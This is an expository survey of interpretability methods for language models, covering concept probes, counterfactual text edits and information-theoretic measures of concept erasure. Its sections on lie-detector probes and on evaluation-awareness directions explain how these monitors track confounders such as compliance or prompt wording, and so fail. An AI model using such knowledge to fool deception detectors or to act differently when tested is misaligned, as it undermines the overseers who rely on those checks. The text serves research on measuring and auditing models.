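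The mismatched entries serve as a baseline. If the gender classifier matched the difference vector for plurals as well as the one for gender, the match would not be evidence about gender. But this baseline compares real concepts only with one another, and the classifier was trained on the same word pairs that produced the difference vector. With 50 pairs and thousands of coordinates, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of the words, and a strong penalty on large weights makes its weights point along the difference vector d. A value near 1 could therefore arise even if the positive word in each pair were chosen at random.

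A suitable null makes exactly that random decision. Draw a sign sᵢ of +1 or −1 for each pair and compute

d(s) = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

then repeat every later step, including the training of the classifier. This keeps the texts and the pairing but removes the consistent orientation that gives the direction its meaning. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, used this null on published directions, with results described below. For word pairs, the test should also use pairs that neither the difference vector nor the classifier has seen.

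Not all of the 27 concepts have minimal pairs. For example, "ant" and "black", which pair a thing with its colour, differ in grammatical category and in almost everything else. Liu and colleagues emphasise that even human annotators find it hard to write sentences that differ in only one concept.

### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

*CEBaB*, a benchmark for methods that explain a model's predictions through concepts, has the largest set of human edits in this literature. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowdworkers to make the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise positive or negative, or to remove it, while leaving everything else as it was. In the paper's toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Five other people then labelled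 each aspect, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. The dataset contains 15,089 texts, including the originals.

Abraham and colleagues use the edits to measure how a concept affects a classifier's output. Let f(x) be the vector of probabilities that the classifier assigns to the five ratings, and let u be the situation behind review x, meaning the visit and the person who describes it. The individual causal concept effect of changing the concept from c to c′ is

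ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), u] − f(x)

Here do(C = c′) means that somebody sets the concept to c′, rather than selecting reviews in which it already has that value. The expectation averages over all the reviews that the same person might have written about the same visit if, say, the food had been bad. CEBaB usually has only one such review x′, so the estimate is

f(x′) − f(x)

Averaging these estimates over all pairs gives the effect for the dataset. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT to predict the overall rating and compared its predictions with the human ratings. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

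| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

They say the two columns align well. That is true for food and noise, and the aspects fall in the same order in both columns, but BERT's response to service is almost 50% larger than the human raters' response.

To score an explanation method, they compare its predicted effect e with the measured effect v = f(x′) − f(x) and average the distance over all pairs. They use three distances:

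cosine distance = 1 − (v · e) / (‖v‖ ‖e‖)

L2 distance = ‖v − e‖

norm difference = | ‖v‖ − ‖e‖ |

The cosine distance compares only directions, the norm difference compares only lengths, and the L2 distance depends on both. Suppose a classifier with three classes has a measured effect of (−0.3, −0.1, 0.4), whose length is 0.51. A method that predicts half of this effect has a cosine distance of 0, while its norm difference and L2 distance are both 0.25. A method that predicts the opposite effect has a norm difference of 0, but its cosine distance is 2 and its L2 distance is 1.02.

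Most of the published methods failed to beat a simple baseline. The baseline finds another real review with the same aspect labels as the edited one and uses the classifier's output on that review in place of f(x′). It was the best method overall at capturing both the direction and size of the effect, though null-space removal, the probe-guided deletion that Kumar and colleagues criticised, tied with it on cosine distance. The comparison was uneven because the baseline used predicted aspect labels and the concept's new value, while null-space removal had neither. Still, a method for estimating a concept's effect from a model's internals should be able to do better than looking up a similar review.

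### Edits change more than the concept

The main objection to minimal pairs is that nobody can change one concept and nothing else. Abraham and colleagues measured how much of each review the editors rewrote, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), and found peaks at about 0.28 and 0.77. They take this as evidence of real changes, but an edit that rewrites three-quarters of a review is not minimal. The aspect labels partly guard against unintended changes. In 99% of edits, the majority of labellers agreed that the target aspect now had the intended value, and the pairs used for measuring effects differ in only one aspect label. However, the labels cover only four aspects. If editors who made a review more negative about the food also wrote shorter or angrier sentences, a classifier's response to length or anger would count as an effect of food.

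Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that human edits only approximate the text that the original process would have produced. They also find the reviews too short and simple, and the four aspects too loosely connected, to test explanations of current models. Their alternative is to specify the process that produces the texts:

1. Draw a causal graph of the concepts and write an equation for each one, which computes its value from the concepts that influence it and a random noise term.
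2. Draw the noise terms, compute the concepts, and give them to a language model along with a template taken from real text and a description of the writer. The model writes the text.
3. For the counterfactual, keep the noise terms, the template and the writer. Set one concept to a new value, recompute every concept that depends on it, and have the language model write the text again.

The language model always picks its most probable next token, so the same inputs give the same text. Only one counterfactual text is therefore possible, and the individual causal concept effect is an exact difference between two outputs. Toker and colleagues built three datasets this way, for detecting diseases, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence.

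They also added order-faithfulness, a measure for methods whose scores have no fixed scale. It compares two concept changes and computes the share of output classes for which the explanation ranks their effects correctly. If better experience raises the probability of "qualified" by 0.30 and a change of race raises it by 0.05, an explanation that scores them 12 and 4 is right about that class, even though the scores are not probabilities.

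Matching gave the best explanations across five models. It looks for an existing text that has the desired concept value and is otherwise similar, judging similarity by the hidden states of a model fine-tuned on the same dataset. The lookup baseline also did well on CEBaB, though Toker and colleagues report that even the best methods leave much room for improvement. Models fine-tuned on the generated data responded to the concepts roughly in line with the causal equations. GPT-4o and some other language models barely responded to demographic concepts, which Toker and colleagues tentatively attribute to training after the initial text prediction. These results concern the models' outputs, not what a probe could decode from their hidden states.

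Generating the pair from a known causal model answers part of the objection, because an explicit rule replaces the editor's guess about what should change. However, the resulting pair may be less minimal than a human edit. Suppose years of experience equals education plus noise, and a candidate has an education score of 3 and a noise term of 2. Lowering education to 1 also lowers experience from 5 to 3. The difference between the two CVs captures the total effect of education, including the part that runs through experience, which is the right quantity for asking what would have happened to a less educated candidate. But if a probe for education responds to the change, it may be detecting the change in experience. To separate the two, the researcher also has to set experience back to 5.

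Wording remains a problem too. Deterministic generation guarantees that the same prompt gives the same text, but a small change to the prompt may still alter the other sentences. Toker and colleagues count any such rewording as part of the concept's effect, because their causal model includes the language model. This is consistent, and the effects are exact for texts generated this way. But CVs written by people might lack the generator's wording patterns, and a probe that had learned those patterns would fail on them. Toker and colleagues acknowledge the artificial setting by calling their counterfactuals "silver" rather than gold.

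### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

If rewording can move a probe, we can measure how much. A paraphrase changes the words and keeps the concept, so the probe's movement under paraphrase is a baseline for its movement when the concept changes. With w for the probe's direction, x′ for a text with the concept changed and x″ for a paraphrase, the comparison is between

|w · (h(x′) − h(x))| and |w · (h(x″) − h(x))|

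Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) used this control in *CG-Probes* on Czech search queries from a cancer centre's website, which they wanted to grade from 0 to 2 for medical urgency, psychological urgency and topic sensitivity. For example, "I have a cough" has no medical urgency, while a swollen face with trouble breathing is an emergency. Their vectors come from embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for search, rather than from a model that generates answers. The directions are average differences between the vectors of high-grade and low-grade queries.

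| Axis | Movement under grade change relative to paraphrase | Movement in expected direction | Fall in F1 after shuffling labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 3.7 times | 94–99% (both urgency axes) | 0.32 |
| Psychological urgency | 6.2 times | 94–99% (both urgency axes) | 0.49 |
| Topic sensitivity | 1.9 times | 78% | 0.37 |

Shuffling the labels does not reveal a problem with the topic sensitivity probe, whose score falls by more than the medical urgency probe's. The paraphrase control does, because rewording a query moves the topic sensitivity score about half as far as changing the query's grade. The problem probably comes from how Řeháček and colleagues built the probe's direction. For medical urgency, 79% of the high-grade queries had a low-grade partner on the same topic. For topic sensitivity, none did, and they compared 82% of the high-grade queries with the average of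 all low-grade queries, which were mostly about administrative matters. A query's topic explains 81% of the variation in the topic sensitivity score, compared with 12% and 22% for the two urgency probes. Řeháček and colleagues conclude that the probe found a direction for topic, not sensitivity.

The ratio also depends on how much of the text each edit changes. Changing the urgency grade from a cough to an emergency may replace the whole query, while a paraphrase may swap only two words. In that case, even the projection onto a direction unrelated to urgency would change more under the grade change than under the paraphrase. A stricter baseline would use paraphrases that change as many words as the grade changes do.

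### Do lie detectors detect lies?

This problem is harder for probes of truth and lying, because truth usually occurs with many other properties. For example, an AI assistant's true answers also tend to be likely and to comply with its instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested which of these properties the probes track. They had three language models answer 1,486 yes/no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant, even if the character believes it.

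In this dataset, the system prompt (the instructions that come before the conversation) reveals whether an answer is true, since only the characters say false things. So von Klinski and colleagues also placed both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt. For example, a conspiracy theorist's prompt now precedes both the statement that the Moon landing was real and the statement that it was staged. This removes the prompt as a cue but reverses two others, because the true answer is now less likely than the false one and doesn't fit the instruction to play the character.

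They then built a separate test for each of three suspected confounders, always setting it against truth:

- **Likelihood:** The model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and most of the earlier answers are wrong. The false answer to the next question is then more likely than the true one.
- **Persona belief:** The prompt describes Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that her answer may agree or disagree with this belief.
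- **Compliance:** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the incorrect one is "[11]", which follows it. Other prompts ask for parentheses, so the shape of the brackets alone doesn't give away the answer.

The table shows how often probes on Llama 3.3 70B ranked a true answer above a false one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 0 means the ranking is always wrong. The table identifies each probe by its training data.

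| Training data | Original prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
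| New probe: facts plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. On compliance, all but one scored below 0.4, and the exception ranked answers the wrong way round in ordinary use. The "Did you lie?" probe would look excellent if evaluated only on the original prompts. It ranked the truth above Nora's stated belief almost every time, so the character's beliefs alone are a poor explanation for its results under the shared prompt.

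A probe that scores near 0 on the compliance test may still respond to truth. Suppose the probe outputs aT + bK, where T is +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and K is +1 for a compliant answer and −1 for a noncompliant one. In the compliance test K is always −T, so the output is (a − b)T. The ranking is perfect if a is greater than b and completely reversed if b is greater, however close the two are. Measuring a and b separately would require all four combinations of T and K, which for this question means adding "[13]" and "(11)".

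The new probe's training data included questions where the system prompt required the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the correct answer was yes. Both answers appeared in the data, labelled by factual correctness, so the probe could not use likelihood or compliance as a proxy for truth on these questions. Its perfect scores on those two tests are therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the shared character prompt is better evidence, because the probe was not trained on those characters. The probe may still depend on untested confounders. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 under the shared prompt, so that low score must have another cause.

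### When the wording determines the direction

Noël kept the main text the same and varied only the wording that introduces the concept. In the first test, the concept was whether a prompt is part of an evaluation. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as an evaluation and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 contrasts around identical task texts. In the second test, the concept was whether a request is harmful. Researchers use this distinction to find a direction for refusal. Noël didn't test truth probes, but many of them also use average differences between two sets of prompts.

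Two directions from the same contrast but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different contrasts averaged 0.37. Some pairs of contrasts share one of their two framings, which raises that average. Noël attributes 27% of the variation in directions to what all contrasts have in common, which implies a cosine of only about 0.27 between directions from contrasts that share neither framing. Adding task texts would not reduce this dependence on the contrast, since a single text already gave almost the same direction as the full set. A researcher who used only one contrast would see a very stable direction and could easily mistake that stability for evidence that the direction represents the concept.

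The choice of contrast also affected whether evaluation awareness, as measured by such probes, appeared to rise or fall with model size, a question on which published results conflict. On four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation with size was positive for 21 of Noël's contrasts and negative for 15. Three contrasts with the same evaluation framing gave correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Four models is a small sample, but when Noël split the test items in half, the trend for each contrast was largely the same in both halves, so the differences between contrasts were not just noise.

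The sign-flip null shows that some of the published scores are barely above chance. Each score is the largest distance from chance, in either direction, across dozens of layers, so even random directions rarely score close to zero. On four models and two prompt formats, directions with random signs scored between 70% and 116% of the published values. One model's score exceeded the null by at least two standard deviations with one format, two other models' scores did so with the other format, and no model's score did so with both. The test prompts were also a poor choice, because a classifier that only counted words separated evaluation from ordinary use with a score of 0.993.

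Noël recommends reporting results for many contrasts instead of one. If models differ as much as the published scores suggest, it would take about nine contrasts to rank them with a reliability of 0.8, a common standard on a scale from 0 to 1. With the smaller differences Noël measured among the Qwen2.5 models, adding contrasts would never raise reliability above 0.54.

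## A distribution in which the concept component is independent of the rest

Editors and paraphrasing programs can rarely change one concept in a text without changing anything else. Guerner and colleagues avoid this problem by randomly recombining parts of the texts' hidden states instead of editing the texts. A verb's grammatical number then can't be predicted from its lemma merely because the two tend to occur together.

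### Splitting and recombining hidden states

We sample a text from the language model, choose one of its positions at random, and record the word at that position and the hidden state h just before it. Repeating this gives a joint distribution of hidden states and words, which Guerner and colleagues call the induced unigram distribution. The word determines the concept value, so "walk" counts as plural and "walks" as singular. p(plural | h) is the sum of the probabilities that the model gives to all plural verbs after h.

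This measure requires no probe, so Guerner and colleagues call it intrinsic, in contrast to usable information, which depends on a chosen class of predictors. The model's output layer takes the probe's place. Its weights are fixed, so there is no probe training that could go wrong. However, the measure only covers concepts that show up in the choice of the next word.

The next step is to choose a concept subspace. If the concept has k values, the subspace has k − 1 dimensions, so for singular and plural it is a single direction u, which we give length 1. The hidden state then splits into

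a = (u · h) u

b = h − a

For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then u · h = 2, so a = (1.2, 1.6) and b = (0.8, −0.6). Adding a and b gives h again. For larger subspaces, a projection matrix P does the same job, with b = Ph. Write A and B for the two parts as random variables. (B now stands for the complement of the concept subspace, not for a baseline representation.)

The vectors a and b are always at right angles, but a particular b may still nearly always come with a particular a, as in the two-verb corpus. The following steps break the link:

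1. Collect a and b from many texts. This gives the observed distributions p(a) and p(b).
2. Define a new distribution over pairs, q(a, b) = p(a) p(b). To sample from it, keep the list of b's in order and shuffle the list of a's.
3. Add each new pair together and pass the sum through the model's output layer, which gives p(C | a, b).
4. Average over a to find out what b alone reveals about the concept:

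q(C | b) = Σₐ p(a) p(C | a, b)

Guerner and colleagues call q the counterfactual unigram distribution, because it gives positive probability to hidden states that no text produces. The corresponding formula for observed data is

p(C | b) = Σₐ p(a | b) p(C | a, b)

The two formulas use the same model response to each pair and differ only in how they weight each a. The formula for observed data weights it by how often it occurs with this b, while the formula for q weights it by how often it occurs overall.

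Null-space removal deletes a, which is different from averaging over it. Suppose a adds +4 or −4 to the log odds of a plural verb, with equal probability, and b adds +1. With a deleted, the log odds are 1, giving a 73% chance of a plural verb. With a averaged out, the chance is 52%, halfway between 99.3% (log odds of 5) and 4.7% (log odds of −3). Averaging over a strong and variable concept part can therefore obscure a weak contribution from the complement.

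The grammatical number of a word such as "walked" depends on its subject, but a recombined hidden state has no text that could contain a subject. The paper's formula therefore labels the word using an unrelated context drawn at random. This makes no difference in the experiments of Guerner and colleagues, because their word lists ignore context.

### An example with four hidden states

Suppose a is either "pl" or "sg", b is either "walk" or "go", and the next word is always a present-tense verb. In this invented corpus, "walk" is usually plural and "go" is usually singular.

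| Hidden state (b, a) | Observed probability | Probability under q | Chance of a plural verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk, pl | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| walk, sg | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| go, sg | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| go, pl | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

Each value of a and of b has an observed probability of 0.5, so q assigns every pair 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The model mostly follows the number part, but when the number part conflicts with the lemma's usual number, it follows the lemma 20% of the time.

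In the observed data, the chance of a plural verb given "walk" is

(0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.84

Under q it is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60

For "go", the chance rises from 0.16 to 0.40. Half of all verbs are plural under both distributions, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit either way. Knowing the lemma leaves 0.634 bits of uncertainty in the observed data and 0.971 bits under q. The information in the lemma therefore falls from 0.366 to 0.029 bits. The same calculation for the other quantities gives:

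| Information about the verb's number | Observed (bits) | Counterfactual (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| In the lemma part, b | 0.366 | 0.029 |
| In the number part, a | 0.758 | 0.531 |
| Sum of the two | 1.123 | 0.560 |
| In the whole hidden state | 0.856 | 0.639 |

Guerner and colleagues use an erasure ratio to measure how well a split removes the concept from b. The ratio is 1 minus the information in b divided by the observed information in the whole hidden state. For the same split of the same hidden states, it is 1 − 0.366/0.856 = 0.57 with the observed information in b and 1 − 0.029/0.856 = 0.97 with the counterfactual information. The erasure therefore looks mediocre by the first measure and nearly perfect by the second.

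The counterfactual figure better reflects how much the lemma affects the model's choice of number. Most of the 0.366 bits came from the tendency of "walk" to appear with plural subjects. The remaining 0.029 bits arise because the lemma sometimes overrides the number part in the model. In the earlier corpus with only "walk" and "goes", the counterfactual calculation reduces the information in the lemma from 0.88 bits to zero, provided the model's choice of number depends only on the number coordinate.

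The information in the whole hidden state also falls, from 0.856 to 0.639 bits, although the model has not changed. The model's predictions are uncertain after pairs in which lemma and number conflict, and these pairs make up 20% of the observed hidden states but 50% of the recombined ones.

### Independence by decree

Guerner and colleagues think the two parts are probably never independent in real hidden states, whatever the concept. They impose independence to find out how the model would respond if the parts varied separately, much as a medical trial assigns a treatment at random even though patients ordinarily choose it for reasons.

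An older paper uses a medical example for the same operation. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, imagine a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also more likely to ask for it. They propose handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age and of who wanted one. If x is vaccination, z is age and y is infection, the chance of infection at a given age is then

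Σₓ p(x) p(y | x, z)

which is the formula for q(C | b), with vaccination in the place of a and age in the place of b. Janzing and colleagues describe it as cutting the arrow from x to y in a causal diagram and feeding the loose end with random values of x. They also suggest simulating these values by shuffling the observed ones.

Their method requires knowing how y would behave for combinations of x and z that never occur, and they point out that observational data can't supply this. Language models are an unusually favourable case because the output layer is a known formula that returns probabilities for any vector, so p(C | a, b) always exists. But we may not learn anything about the model's normal operation from its value for a vector that no text produces.

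Information theorists had also arrived at this quantity. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) credits Ay and Polani with pointing out that measuring causal influence through shared information requires probabilities under intervention, not observation. Their measure, information flow, is the mutual information between a cause and an effect when somebody sets the cause at random. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) explains that setting the cause at random removes any relationship due to a common cause. In a language model, the text is the common cause of a and b. If we set b at random and leave a with its usual distribution, the concept follows q(C | b). The counterfactual information in b is therefore the information flow from b to the concept, and the same holds for a.

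Independence can also be a goal of training. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), an encoder turns a hidden state into a new vector z, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state from z and the concept value. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and statistical independence between z and the concept. Training can fail to achieve this independence, so it makes sense to test for it, unlike the independence of a and b under q, which holds by definition.

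The two kinds of independence also treat correlated features differently. In the corpus with only "walk" and "goes", a vector z that is independent of number can't contain the lemma, because the lemma determines the number. The decoder has to infer the lemma from the number. If a researcher uses it to make a hidden state for "walk" singular, it will produce one for "goes". Under q, the complement can keep the lemma, and combining it with a singular part should give a hidden state for "walks".

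### Four criteria for a good split

Low counterfactual information in b is not enough, because if we take the whole hidden-state space as the concept subspace, b is always zero and contains no information. Guerner and colleagues therefore define four criteria, each requiring a quantity to be below a small number ε. Y denotes the next word, and I_q denotes mutual information under q.

**Erasure.** The complement should contain almost no information about the concept:

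I_q(C; B) < ε

**Encapsulation.** The concept part should contain almost all the information about the concept that the whole hidden state contains:

I_q(C; H) − I_q(C; A) < ε

**Containment.** Once we know the concept's value, the concept part should reveal almost nothing more about the next word:

I_q(Y; A | C) < ε

**Stability.** Once we know the concept's value, the complement should reveal almost as much about the next word as the whole hidden state does:

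I_q(Y; H | C) − I_q(Y; B | C) < ε

If the concept subspace is the whole space, the split passes the first two criteria perfectly but fails containment, because a identifies the lemma as well as the number. If the concept subspace is empty, the split passes containment and stability but fails erasure, because everything is still in b.

In the four-state example, the lemma part carries 0.029 bits of information about number, which is the erasure value. The encapsulation value is 0.639 − 0.531 = 0.108 bits. To calculate the other two, we assume that the lemma of the next verb always matches b. The stability value is then zero, because once we know that the verb is plural, the lemma part determines which plural verb it is and the number part adds no information.

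Containment is 0.079 bits, even though a was supposed to represent only number. If we know that the verb is plural and a is "sg", the lemma must be "walk", because "sg" with "go" never produces a plural verb. So once we know the verb's number, a gives information about the lemma, even though a doesn't store the lemma and is independent of b under q. Two independent causes generally become informative about each other when their outcome is known.

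Containment can be imperfect even when the concept subspace contains no other information, because the model may not follow the concept part perfectly. That is the only cause in this example. Guerner and colleagues, however, take imperfect containment as a sign that the subspace contains other information.

### When the parts do not add up to the whole

In the observed data, the information about number in the two parts added up to 1.123 bits, although the verb's number has only 1 bit of uncertainty. Independence eliminates this double counting, but the counterfactual information in the parts then adds up to 0.560 bits, less than the 0.639 bits in the whole hidden state.

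The shortfall has an exact formula. When A and B are independent,

I_q(C; H) − I_q(C; A) − I_q(C; B) = I_q(A; B | C)

The right-hand side is the information that a and b share given the concept's value. It is never negative, so under q the parts never add up to more than the whole. In the example it is 0.079 bits, the same as the containment value, because the lemma of the next verb always matches b.

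Guerner and colleagues prove that the two parts of the information add up to the total if the split satisfies erasure and encapsulation and ε goes to zero. The shortfall is the encapsulation value minus the erasure value (0.108 − 0.029 = 0.079), so it goes to zero if both values do. For an imperfect split, the theorem only guarantees that the shortfall is less than ε. It doesn't justify treating the two parts as shares of a total when erasure and encapsulation are far from perfect.

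The shortfall can equal all the information that the whole has about the concept. In the earlier example, a verb is plural exactly when two random signs agree. If a is one sign and b is the other, neither alone has any information about number. A researcher who measured only erasure would conclude that the complement is free of the concept, even though changing the sign of b would change the number of every verb. Measuring encapsulation would reveal the problem, because a has one bit less information about number than the whole.

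Janzing and colleagues used this kind of example to argue that information flow is not a satisfactory measure of causal strength. They require that a cause with zero strength can be removed without consequence, and here it can't. Their own measure compares the model's response to each observed hidden state with its average response when one part is random. For the lemma part, this is

Σ p(a, b) Σ p(c | a, b) log₂ [p(c | a, b) / q(c | a)]

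where the first sum runs over all pairs of a and b and the second over the values of the concept. In the example with two signs, under independence, this gives 1 bit for each part.

In the four-state example, we now have several answers to the question of how much the lemma matters for the verb's number:

| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| Observed information in the lemma part | 0.366 |
| Counterfactual information in the lemma part | 0.029 |
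| Counterfactual information that the lemma part adds to the number part | 0.108 |
| Causal strength as defined by Janzing and colleagues | 0.134 |

The last three all remove the correlation between lemma and number, yet they differ by a factor of more than four. The smallest figure averages over a, which hides much of the lemma's influence for the same reason that averaging gave 52% instead of 73% in the log-odds example. The next one, the encapsulation value, measures what the lemma adds when we already know a. The causal strength measures something similar but weights hidden states by how often they occur in real data. An erasure ratio of 0.97 therefore doesn't mean the lemma has only 3% of the influence on number.

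### Ratios that exceed 1

Guerner and colleagues convert their criteria into ratios, which they expect to lie between 0 and 1, where higher is better. They also add a ratio for reconstruction, which relates the sum of the parts to the whole. Each ratio divides counterfactual information by observed information. The table gives the values for the four-state example, first with this definition and then with counterfactual information in both the numerator and the denominator.

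| Ratio | Definition | As published | Counterfactual denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 1 − I_q(C; B) / I(C; H) | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Encapsulation | I_q(C; A) / I(C; H) | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Reconstruction | [I_q(C; A) + I_q(C; B)] / I(C; H) | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Containment | 1 − I_q(Y; A \| C) / I(Y; H \| C) | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Stability | I_q(Y; B \| C) / I(Y; H \| C) | 1.53 | 1.00 |

The stability ratio can reach 1.53 because its numerator and denominator refer to different mixtures of hidden states, so it can't be read as the percentage of information that the complement preserves. In the observed data, used for the denominator, "walk" accounts for 84% of plural verbs, so knowing that a verb is plural leaves little uncertainty about the lemma for the hidden state to remove. Under q, used for the numerator, "walk" accounts for only 60% of plural verbs. This leaves more uncertainty about the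 lemma, and the lemma part removes all of it, which makes the numerator larger.

The ratios for the concept can also exceed 1. If the observed probabilities are swapped, so that the two conflicting pairs have 0.4 each and the other two 0.1 each, the overall frequencies of a and b stay at 0.5, so q and everything computed from it stay the same. But the model is now undecided after 80% of observed hidden states, and the observed information falls from 0.856 to 0.422 bits. The encapsulation ratio becomes 0.531/0.422 = 1.26, and the reconstruction ratio 1.33. The highest published reconstruction ratio is 1.21.

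With the counterfactual total in the denominator, every ratio stays between 0 and 1 apart from estimation error. The published version instead divides by the information that hidden states contain on real text, which has the advantage of staying the same when a researcher tries a different split. But an encapsulation ratio of 0.62 in that version could mean that the concept part misses much of the information, that recombination made the model's predictions less certain overall, or both, as in the example. Reporting I_q(C; H) next to I(C; H) would let readers distinguish these effects.

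### The concept as a cause

So far, the concept has been a label on the word that comes out of the model. To justify the name "counterfactual", Guerner and colleagues propose a causal story in which it comes earlier:

1. The text influences the value of the concept, C, without fully determining it.
2. C influences the concept part a, and the text influences the complement b.
3. Together, a and b determine the probabilities of the next word.

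In this causal model, a and b are correlated because the text affects b and also affects a through C. Setting C regardless of the text, written do(C = c) in causal inference, removes the arrow from the text to C. The text then affects only b, and C affects only a. If we choose each value of C as often as it normally occurs, a and b keep their usual distributions but become independent, so their joint distribution is q(a, b) = p(a) p(b).

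Guerner and colleagues prove that under such an intervention, the split satisfies all four criteria for every positive ε, so that all four quantities are zero. The proof takes them in turn:

- **Erasure:** After the intervention, nothing connects C with b, so b has no information about C.
- **Encapsulation:** C affects the hidden state only through a, so b can't add anything about C to what a provides.
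- **Containment:** The proof assumes that C determines a completely. Once we know C, a is a constant, and a constant has no information about the next word.
- **Stability:** For the same reason, adding a to b doesn't help to predict the next word when C is known.

In the causal story, C introduces additional randomness before the model computes a, but in an ordinary decoder-only model the hidden state is a deterministic function of the text. Guerner and colleagues justify the added randomness by pointing out that the text may leave the next word's concept value open, and they call it a minor departure from reality. It seems more than minor, because the model settles that value only when it samples the word, after it has computed the hidden state. After "The", for example, the next noun may be singular or plural, but the hidden state is the same in both cases, so the noun's grammatical number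 can't have influenced it.

The assumption that C determines a is also strong. It allows a only two values, one for singular and one for plural, whereas real hidden states vary continuously along any direction. If plural texts differ in their position along u, and that position makes some verbs more likely, containment fails.

The third difficulty is that the theorem and the metric use C for different things. In the theorem, C is a hidden cause of a, while in the metric it is the number of the verb the model produces. Suppose that in the four-state example a hidden cause sets a to "pl" or "sg" and we intervene on it. All the theorem's assumptions then hold, so the lemma part has zero bits of information about the hidden cause. But it still has 0.029 bits about the number of the verb, because the model sometimes follows the lemma instead. For the theorem to apply to the metric, the model would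 also have to produce a verb whose number always matches the hidden cause.

The theorem therefore shows that the four criteria are compatible and describe what a clean causal role for the concept would look like, but it is not evidence that any model has this structure. Guerner and colleagues claim little more than this, and they acknowledge that their causal analysis may depend on restrictive assumptions that don't fully hold in practice.

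The causal story also suggests how to make a model produce a chosen concept value. To request a plural verb, keep b from the current text and take a from texts that call for a plural:

p(y | b, do(C = c)) = Σ_g p(y | b + a_g) p(g | c)

Here g runs over hidden states from texts with concept value c, and a_g is the concept part of g. The formula differs from the one for q only in using the a's for one concept value instead of all of them. Guerner and colleagues contrast it with a method by Yang and Klein, which trains a classifier to predict the concept from the hidden state and uses its output to reweight the model's next-word probabilities. In the causal diagram for that method, no arrow leads from the concept to the next word, so setting the concept by intervention would not affect the next word. The method can only select words associated with the desired value.

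### Is the correct subspace optimal?

Guerner and colleagues answer the objection that independence is unrealistic by saying that the distribution doesn't need to be realistic. They want a metric that gives the correct subspace the best score, and observed information fails to do this on the two-verb corpus.

For a single pair of words, we can check this. Suppose that the model chooses between "walk" and "walks" from its last hidden state. By the formula for next-word probabilities, the log odds of "walk" are

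(e_walk − e_walks) · h

where e_walk and e_walks are the stored vectors of the two words. Call their difference d. If we take the direction of d as the concept subspace, the complement b is perpendicular to d and has no effect on the choice. Erasure and encapsulation are then perfect under q, however strongly a and b are correlated in real text.

If the concept subspace points in any direction other than d, some of d remains in the complement, and the chance of "walk" increases with d · b for every value of a. It therefore also increases after averaging over a, so b contains some information about number unless d · b is the same for all hidden states. The defence works well in this simple case.

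The same reasoning extends to many verbs if every plural form differs from its singular by the same vector d, because d · h then still determines the log odds of a plural. In real models, the difference between "walk" and "walks" need not be parallel to that between "go" and "goes". There may then be no single direction that satisfies the criteria perfectly, and so no "correct subspace". Guerner and colleagues allow for this by claiming their result only if such a subspace exists.

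The exception also applies to the paper's own example, the corpus with only "walk" and "goes". Suppose that all the hidden states lie on two points, and we choose the slanted direction that joins them as the concept subspace. The complement is then the same for both verbs, so recombination changes nothing, because b has only one value. The complement has no information about number, and the concept part has all of it. Knowing the number also tells us the verb, so containment and stability are perfect as well. The slanted direction therefore gets the same perfect scores on all four criteria as the correct one, even though it mixes number with lemma.

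The correct subspace is optimal in this corpus, as Guerner and colleagues state, but it isn't the only optimum. *MUtE* (2026), which develops a method for removing concepts, treats such ambiguity as inherent in erasure, because the goal of removing a concept doesn't determine how to remove it. Recombination can separate number from lemma only if the researcher has already chosen a direction that separates them, or if the data contain hidden states that pair them differently. A few texts that call for "walks" or "go" are enough to make the slanted direction no longer optimal, since its complement then varies with number.

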